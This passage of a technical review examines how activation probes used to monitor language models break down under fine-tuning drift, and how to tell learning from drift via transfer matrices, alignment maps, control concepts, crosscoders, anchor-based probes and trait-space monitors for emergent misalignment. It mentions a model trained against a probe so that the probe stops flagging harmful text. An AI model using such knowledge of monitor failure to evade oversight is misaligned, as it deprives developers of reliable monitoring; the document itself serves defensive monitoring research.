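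Resetting the threshold also gives a fairer measure of the update's effect. At an equal false-positive rate, the Mistral probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the update, down from 40% before. With the old threshold it caught 79%, but only because it flagged more prompts of every kind.

Duan instead repaired the activations with a map fitted on unlabelled prompts. In this test, 111 of 216 cells needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by a lenient criterion. A repair succeeded if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have counted as repaired at 0.71.

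The typical repair worked much better than that. With the best maps, personal-information probes scored between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmful-prompt probes scored between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on pairing the activations correctly.

However, restoring AUROC did not reliably restore the threshold's intended false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on their 18 comparisons and on their own nine fine-tuned models. With a ridge map, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the false-positive rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it was wrong by that much in 13 cases. One likely reason is that regression predictions vary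 less than the quantities they predict. The mapped scores would then have the wrong spread, which matters because a 1% threshold depends on the extreme scores. A developer who uses a map should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

Fitting a map also takes more data when the model is wider. For Dingeto's 256-number activations, each output coordinate has 257 unknowns, so 7,000 pairs are plenty. With 4,096-number activations, the same 7,000 pairs would provide fewer than two examples per unknown, and the developer would need more prompts or a penalty like the one in the ridge map.

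### Why the results differ

Duan found large falls in AUROC in almost half of the fine-tuning cells, while Shire and Kim found almost none after much larger updates. Probe design probably explains much of the difference. Duan fitted each probe on at most about 600 examples and used the last token of the prompt. Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples, averaged the activations over many tokens, and chose the penalty that worked best on the old model. Averaging reduces the influence of the last position, where the model prepares its answer and fine-tuning is likely to have the most effect. In a small test, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost more than those on the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030).

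The penalty matters because a probe trained on few examples with thousands of coordinates can put weight on directions that are barely related to the label. Drift along those directions changes the probe's scores. When Shire and Kim replaced their chosen penalty with a weaker standard one, the largest drop in AUROC at any layer increased from 0.106 to 0.157.

Even the smaller of those figures is far above the 0.0058 they report for their main comparisons, which use only the layer with the best AUROC before the update. Duan included six fixed layers, regardless of how well probes performed on them, and found losses at most depths. For LoRA on a quantised model, the middle layers did worst. The transformer probe of Liu and colleagues doesn't depend on a single layer, so it may be able to compensate for drift in some layers with information from others, though no test isolates this.

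The effect of an update also seems to depend on the stage of training. In the second group of updates, supervised fine-tuning of OLMo's base model multiplied the false-positive rate by almost six, but the next two steps changed it by only 5% to 6%. The later steps of another model, Tulu 3, lowered its rate by 10% to 22%. Shire and Kim also describe two concurrent studies with similar results. In one, most of the loss came from the supervised stage, and in the other, updates to a post-trained model moved thresholds less than updates to a base model.

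Shire and Kim come closest to testing pretraining with two updates between base models, which had different effects. The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B tripled the false-positive rate at the chosen layer, while the update from Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 left it almost unchanged.

The number of training steps is a poor guide to drift. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on general instructions and on safety data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. After 100 steps on the safety data, it was only 10 times the target.

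The two datasets differed most in the direction of the change. Measured in units of each coordinate's normal spread, the average benign activation moved by 29 after 25 steps of training on general data and by 51 after 25 steps on safety data. Nearly all of this movement was perpendicular to the probe's direction. Multiplying each length by its reported cosine with the probe gives a movement of about 0.04 along the probe's direction for the general data and 2.1 for the safety data. A large movement in a model's activations can therefore leave a particular probe unaffected, while a much smaller one along the probe's direction can ruin it.

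Similar training can also affect models differently. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned two models on synthetic documents about invented entities and behaviours. Truth probes from the original models told real entities from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84. After fine-tuning, the same probes' AUROC fell to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B but only to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

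The training also made both models treat made-up people and companies as real, so the deterioration of Qwen's probe is not pure drift. But the gap between stated belief in real and made-up entities shrank by 56 percentage points for Qwen and 55 for Llama, so the change in beliefs doesn't explain why only Qwen's probe deteriorated. When Nutter and colleagues trained the added weights on Qwen's base model and then attached them to the finished one, the probe's AUROC fell only to 0.75. The same documents can therefore produce different amounts of drift depending on when in the model's development the training takes place.

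In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes could still detect dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, even in the extreme case described earlier, where a model is trained against a probe.

The learning rate is another plausible cause, since a higher rate makes each step change the weights more. Pretraining usually ends with a low rate, which could help old probes keep working late in a run. But Dingeto, Duan, Shire and Kim and Liu and colleagues don't report frozen-probe tests that vary the learning rate alone. The most useful missing experiment would apply frozen linear probes to closely spaced pretraining checkpoints of one large model, starting near step zero, and repeat this at two or three learning rates.

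## Telling learning apart from drift

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has to separate learning from drift within the run they are monitoring. Most remedies compare the first probe curve with additional ones, and each remedy depends on an assumption about drift that may not hold.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix combines refitted and frozen probes. The developer fits a probe at every checkpoint and tests each one on held-out activations from every checkpoint. Entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the score of the probe from checkpoint *i* on activations from checkpoint *j*. The diagonal is the curve for the refitted probes, and each row is the curve for one frozen probe. With 200 checkpoints, the matrix has 40,000 entries but takes only 200 fits, because the developer can store each probe's weights and reuse them on stored activations.

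Entries in the same column are the easiest to compare, since they come from the same activations. If the scores are AUROCs and the two-class model from the earlier section holds, then

cos θ = Φ⁻¹(*A*ᵢⱼ) / Φ⁻¹(*A*ⱼⱼ)

where θ is the angle between the class directions at the two checkpoints. The separation between the classes cancels out, which doesn't happen with the simple gap between frozen and refitted scores. A frozen score of 0.76 beside a refitted score of 0.92 means a rotation of 60°, and so does 0.92 beside 0.998, although the first gap is twice as large.

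The ratio is useless near the ceiling, where Φ⁻¹ changes sharply with each test item, and near chance, where its numerator and denominator are both mostly noise. It is also biased when the classes move apart, because the earlier probe was harder to fit when they were closer together. With 160 training examples and 1,024 dimensions, a rise in μ/σ from 1 to 2 without any rotation gives a ratio of 0.59, which looks like a rotation of 54°. With 10,000 examples, the false rotation would still be about 15°. Comparing the probes' weight vectors directly is probably no better. Shire and Kim mention a study by Tsatsos in which the angle between two models' safety directions was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked.

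A 2026 forum post reports several rows of such a matrix for OLMo-3 7B. The researchers used 39 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. For each of seven kinds of harmful prompt, they made a simple linear probe by taking the average activation at layer 15 and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. They then tested directions for general harmfulness from several stages at all the checkpoints.

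Directions from the finished model worked well only on checkpoints from about step 80,000 onward. Directions refitted at each checkpoint worked from the start, with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher even in the untrained network. The sudden rise in the finished model's directions is therefore false emergence, since the scores of the refitted directions stayed nearly flat. But the refitted directions don't show when the model came to grasp harmfulness either, because an untrained network can only pass on differences in the wording of the prompts.

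The other rows suggest that the representation settled in stages. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but worked less well after post-training, while those from step 80,000 onwards worked both during pretraining and after post-training. The checkpoints in that part of the run are 10,000 steps apart, so the figure of 80,000 is approximate.

### Aligning the activations

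An aligned probe tries to undo the drift before taking a reading. Let *X* contain the old checkpoint's activations on a set of prompts, with one row per prompt, and let *Y* contain the new checkpoint's activations on the same prompts. Subtract each column's average from both. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection *R* that minimises

‖*YR* − *X*‖²

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition *Y*ᵀ*X* = *USV*ᵀ, which gives *R* = *UV*ᵀ. An affine map drops the restriction to rotations and reflections. With a penalty λ on large entries, it is

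*B* = (*Y*ᵀ*Y* + λ*I*)⁻¹*Y*ᵀ*X*

and the averages supply the fixed shift. A rotation leaves all distances alone, so it can't pull two overlapping classes apart. An affine map can also undo stretching, which matters because rotation repaired only about half of the damage in Dingeto's tests.

Both methods aim to recover the old activations, and this limits their use for early warning. Applying the old probe *w* after the affine map is the same as applying the weights *Bw* directly to the new activations, and

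*Bw* = (*Y*ᵀ*Y* + λ*I*)⁻¹*Y*ᵀ(*Xw*)

Here *Xw* is the list of the old probe's scores, apart from a constant, so the formula is a penalised regression that predicts those scores from the new activations. In effect, the aligned probe is a new linear probe trained on the old probe's output instead of true labels. If the old probe was at chance because the model hadn't yet learned the concept, a perfect map will leave the aligned probe at chance too.

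The aligned probe's accuracy can fall even while the network improves. Suppose the old probe's score is +1 or −1, depending on the label, plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the probe 84.1% accurate. After more training, one direction in the activations carries +2 or −2 plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a second direction still carries each example's old error. A refitted probe uses only the first direction and is 97.7% accurate. The regression gives the first direction a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 1, because the old errors help it reproduce the old scores. The aligned probe is therefore only 77% accurate. If the new activations carried no trace of the old errors, it would match the refitted probe.

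Alignment works better for maintaining a monitor of something the model already represents. Duan used it this way to restore frozen probes after a model update.

A developer can also run the alignment backwards in time by fitting a probe at a late checkpoint and mapping the early activations into the late coordinates. This regression tests whether the early activations could already predict the late probe's scores. If they could, a rise in the frozen curve was false emergence. The developer needs to run the same test on the untrained network, since early success might again come from the wording of the prompts.

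When an aligned probe scores below a refitted one, the cause is hard to identify. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that applied frozen probes to OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B throughout post-training. Alignment closed much of the gap to the refitted probes, but the aligned probes' scores sometimes levelled off below the refitted ones, and in some cases they were worse than those of the unaligned frozen probes. The remaining gap could come from drift that a linear map can't undo, a poorly fitted map, or new information.

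Correcting the scores instead of the activations has the same problem. Another concurrent study that Shire and Kim describe used probes to predict a vision-language model's errors. It shows that no correction computed only from unlabelled scores can be well calibrated after every update. If all the scores rise, the representation may have shifted or the model may be making more errors, and telling the two apart requires labelled examples.

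### Control concepts

If drift affects the whole network, it should also change the scores of probes for unrelated concepts. A developer can track several control concepts, such as tense, sentiment and the language of a text, and subtract their average change from the target's:

net gain = (change in target) − (average change in controls)

Suppose a refitted probe's score for multi-digit addition rises from 0.62 to 0.81 between two checkpoints, while the average score for the controls rises from 0.60 to 0.74. Addition gained 0.19 and the controls gained 0.14, a difference of 0.05. About three quarters of the apparent progress in addition also occurred for unrelated concepts.

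With ten controls and 40 test items per concept, the standard error of this net gain is about 0.10 if errors are independent, so a gain of 0.05 could easily be noise. With 2,000 items per concept, the standard error would be about 0.015.

The subtraction also assumes that equal changes in accuracy mean the same thing for every concept. If the controls had instead risen from 0.90 to 0.96, the net gain would rise to 0.13, mostly because the controls were already near the ceiling. In the two-class model, μ/σ grows by 0.57 for the target and by 0.47 for these controls. The controls should start at about the same accuracy as the target and have a similar bag-of-words score.

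The OLMo harmfulness directions show why a developer might want controls. AUROC followed nearly the same path for all seven kinds of harm. The average activations for harmful and harmless prompts also jumped at the same checkpoints. Both findings suggest that the scores moved because the whole representation changed, rather than because the model learned separately about drugs, privacy or violence.

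However, the shared path is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly results from how the directions are defined. All seven start from the average of harmless prompts from the same dataset, so any change that moves those prompts relative to the harmful ones will move every direction together. Related categories also make poor controls for each other, since subtracting the result for violence from the result for privacy would remove whatever the model had learned about harm in general.

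The researchers also tracked truthfulness, which is a better control. Its AUROC rose during pretraining instead of starting near the ceiling, and its curve lacked several of the dips seen for harmfulness. They suspect that differences between the datasets explain the contrast, and two further tests support this. When a language model reworded the harmfulness test prompts, AUROC at early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. On outside data in which the harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones, AUROC started near chance and rose fairly steadily. A control concept can remove this kind of artefact only if its prompts have the same surface cues.

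The main objection to subtracting controls is that a new general ability may improve a model's encoding of every concept at once, including the controls. A model that learns to combine words across a sentence might get better at encoding tense, sentiment and arithmetic in the same few thousand steps. Subtracting the controls would then leave a net gain close to zero, even though the model had learned something important. A clear net gain is evidence of learning specific to the target, but its absence doesn't show that only drift occurred.

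A second kind of control may help. The developer could assign random tags to the names in the prompts, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, and track how well a probe learns them. The network isn't trained on these tags, but growth in the scale of the activations could still make them easier to fit. If probe accuracy rises for both the random tags and the real concepts, easier fitting is a plausible explanation. If it rises only for the real concepts, general learning is more likely. This test won't detect every artefact, because a change that helps with real concepts might make individual names harder to read.

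### Crosscoders

A crosscoder describes several checkpoints with one shared list of features. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Separate autoencoders for two checkpoints would produce two lists with no obvious correspondence. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints of three language models with about a billion parameters each.

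For each token, the crosscoder receives the middle-layer activation *x*_c from every checkpoint *c* and computes one shared set of feature strengths:

*f* = ReLU(Σ_c *E*_c *x*_c + *a*)

It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from those strengths:

*x̂*_c = *D*_c *f* + *b*_c

Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most of the 16,384 features at zero for each token. Column *i* of *D*_c is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *c*. Each checkpoint has its own columns, so a feature can keep its identity while its direction changes. If its columns at two checkpoints have similar lengths but different directions, the feature has drifted without appearing or disappearing.

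The lengths of a feature's decoder columns give a first measure of when it appears. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the column's length at the later checkpoint divided by the sum of its lengths at both. A value near 1 means the feature is mostly present at the later checkpoint, and a value near 0.5 means it is equally present at both.

This doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, so Bayazit and colleagues also measured each feature's effect on behaviour. The effect *I* is the change in log *p*(wrong word) − log *p*(correct word) when the feature's strength becomes zero. They define the relative indirect effect as

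|*I*₂| / (|*I*₁| + |*I*₂|)

A value near 1 means the feature matters for the task mainly at the later checkpoint. The effects were estimated from gradients, which takes much less compute than switching off thousands of features one at a time.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" over "are" after "the farmer". Pythia-1B went from near chance after 128 million tokens of training to over 90% accuracy after 4 billion. Early on, the influential features mostly responded to particular word pieces, such as the "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to broader grammatical classes. The way the model solved the task kept changing long after its accuracy had levelled off. One feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens, compared with 1% at 4 billion and none at 1 billion.

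Bayazit and colleagues checked the estimates by individually switching off the ten most important features for each task. In Pythia, the ratio of the measured effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. For one of the four tasks, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the correlations were 0.934 and 0.316. So around the time an ability emerges, the presence of a feature can be a poor indicator of how much the model uses it.

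These results describe a finished run and give no lead times. Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints after seeing where accuracy and activations changed, and their three-way comparison in Pythia goes from 1 billion tokens to 4 billion and then to 286 billion. A developer monitoring a live run would have to train a new crosscoder for each comparison. Training one for a pair of these small models took about six hours on one GPU.

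A crosscoder also loses information. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with a three-way crosscoder's reconstruction of them, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint and by 0.54 at the 286-billion-token checkpoint. They attribute the smaller increase to the early checkpoint's already high loss. A crosscoder that misses this much of the later model could miss a new ability.

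### Distances to anchor prompts

Relative representations describe an activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The developer chooses, say, 300 anchor prompts and records their activations. For a new prompt with activation *h*, they compute the angle to each anchor *a*ᵢ:

*r*ᵢ = arccos(*h* · *a*ᵢ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*a*ᵢ‖))

The developer trains an ordinary probe on the 300 angles instead of the original coordinates. If a rotation *Q* acts on both the prompt and the anchor, then *Qh* · *Qa*ᵢ = *h* · *a*ᵢ, so the angle stays the same. Uniform rescaling doesn't change the angle either. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes this as invariance to angle-preserving transformations.

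Translation changes the angles between vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (1, 1) to both reduces the angle to 37°. Subtracting the average activation at each checkpoint would remove the effect of translation, but stretching some coordinates more than others would still change the angles. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) modifies the similarity measure. A fully whitened inner product, *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*a* with Σ the covariance of the activations, is unchanged by any invertible linear map, but estimating Σ takes more examples than there are coordinates. According to the paper, anchors that are redundant or cover the data poorly also limit the quality of the representation. If the anchors are unrelated to a new ability, the similarities may therefore barely change as it emerges.

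*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) used angles to transfer probes between separately trained models. The main version joins the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so layers don't have to be matched between models. When they chose the best source model without using labels from the target, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of their AUROC above chance, depending on the type of task. Ordinary probes on trivia questions performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' activations have the same width.

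They also tested probes for unsafe prompts after fine-tuning the same model. On Qwen2.5-7B, standard probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUROC, while anchored probes on six joined layers lost only 0.1 to 1.2. On the 3-billion-parameter version, standard probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2.

Rotation invariance can't explain these results, even though they look like strong evidence that angles solve the drift problem. Bakker and Louizos got them using the anchors' activations from the original model, and the angle between a rotated activation and an unrotated anchor changes. When they ran the anchors through the updated model too, the joined-layer probes usually did no better and sometimes did worse. For example, one loss on the smaller model grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

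The number of layers may matter more than the anchors. Anchored probes on single layers of the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 to 13.0 points, more than the standard probes did. The comparison doesn't include a standard probe on the same six joined layers, which would help separate the two explanations. Running the anchors through the updated model roughly halved the single-layer losses, so some of the drift within a layer seems to move prompts and anchors together.

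A finished model already has the ability and plenty of labelled examples, which makes it a convenient source of an anchored probe for monitoring a new model during training. Bakker and Louizos found that probes transfer poorly to models that are weak at the task, although they didn't test pretraining checkpoints. On one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest accuracy. Its own probe still worked well, but probes from all five other models were near chance. Across their trivia tests, transfer was strongly associated with the target model's accuracy. An early checkpoint is also a weak model, so the transferred probe's score might rise only as the behaviour improves and give no advance notice.

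Transfer can be poor even for strong models. Transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.52 for predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a mathematics problem, while probes trained on that model reached 0.79. A low score from a transferred probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Drift as the signal

Some monitors use shifts in a model's activations as the warning instead of trying to remove them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

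Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they combined 30 questions with five instructions that encouraged it and five that discouraged it. The direction *d*ₜ is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length one. At each checkpoint *k*, they ran 115 neutral prompts and computed how far the average activation *h̄*ₖ had moved from its starting value *h̄*₀ along each direction:

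Δ*s*ₜ = (*h̄*ₖ − *h̄*₀) · *d*ₜ

They divided the seven numbers by the length of *h̄*₀ and gave them to a random forest, a nonlinear model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicted the percentage of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% triggered an alarm.

The monitor was calibrated on four fine-tuning datasets and tested on three others. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989.

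Almost any fine-tuning moves a model's activations, so a monitor needs to detect more than general movement. Nghiem and colleagues' controls test this unusually well. A monitor that used only the total distance moved missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints. Using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 37%, and using seven random directions missed 44% on average.

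The study's strongest control used a fourth dataset, on extreme sports. The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far along the trait directions as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. The pattern of movement across the seven traits therefore provided information about misalignment beyond what the size of the movement provided.

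The monitor gave almost no advance notice. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests.

The monitor also depends heavily on calibration. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. Without recalibration, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When calibration excluded the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints overall. A developer who wants warning of an ability that no model has yet shown would have no examples of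 it to calibrate on.

### Reading the curves together

To use the table, you need a refitted probe, a frozen probe from one checkpoint, a version of that frozen probe aligned with an affine map, and refitted probes for unrelated control concepts.

| Refitted | Frozen | Aligned | Controls | Likeliest reading | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Flat | Learning along a direction the old probe already reads | A surface cue in the target's prompts |
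| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | Flat | Learning that the old probe can't read | Easier fitting that affects only this label |
| Up | Any | Any | Up | A general change in the network | Broad learning, easier fitting, or both |
| Flat | Down | Flat | Flat | Drift, with the information still present | A saturated probe that hides a real change |
| Flat | Down | Down | Flat | Drift that the map can't undo | Too few prompts to fit the map |
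| Flat | Up | Flat | Flat | False emergence, often with a probe from a late checkpoint | A shift that happens to improve the old boundary |
| Down | Down | Down | Flat | Loss of the information at this layer | Movement to another layer or token position |
| Down | Down | Down | Down | General disruption | Smaller activations with an unchanged penalty |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat | No change that a linear probe can detect here | Saturation, or learning in later layers |

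The fourth row is clearest when the probes are below their ceiling. The models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fit that row's first two columns, since the frozen probe stopped flagging harmful text while new probes could still separate it.

A rise in all four curves is much harder to interpret. Rescaling the activations, adding training examples and tracking random tags can make it less likely that the curves rose because the probes became easier to fit. But a developer would still need a probe with more specific labels or a behavioural test to find out whether a broad improvement includes the ability they are worried about.

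The second row matters most for early warning, but frozen and aligned probes help least there. Before the network has learned anything about the target, a probe fitted to it performs at chance, so there is no useful direction to freeze and no accurate reading for an alignment map to restore. The first warning has to come from the refitted probe, judged against its controls. A frozen probe becomes informative only after the refitted probe first rises above chance, when the developer can freeze the probe fitted at that checkpoint and test it on earlier and later ones.
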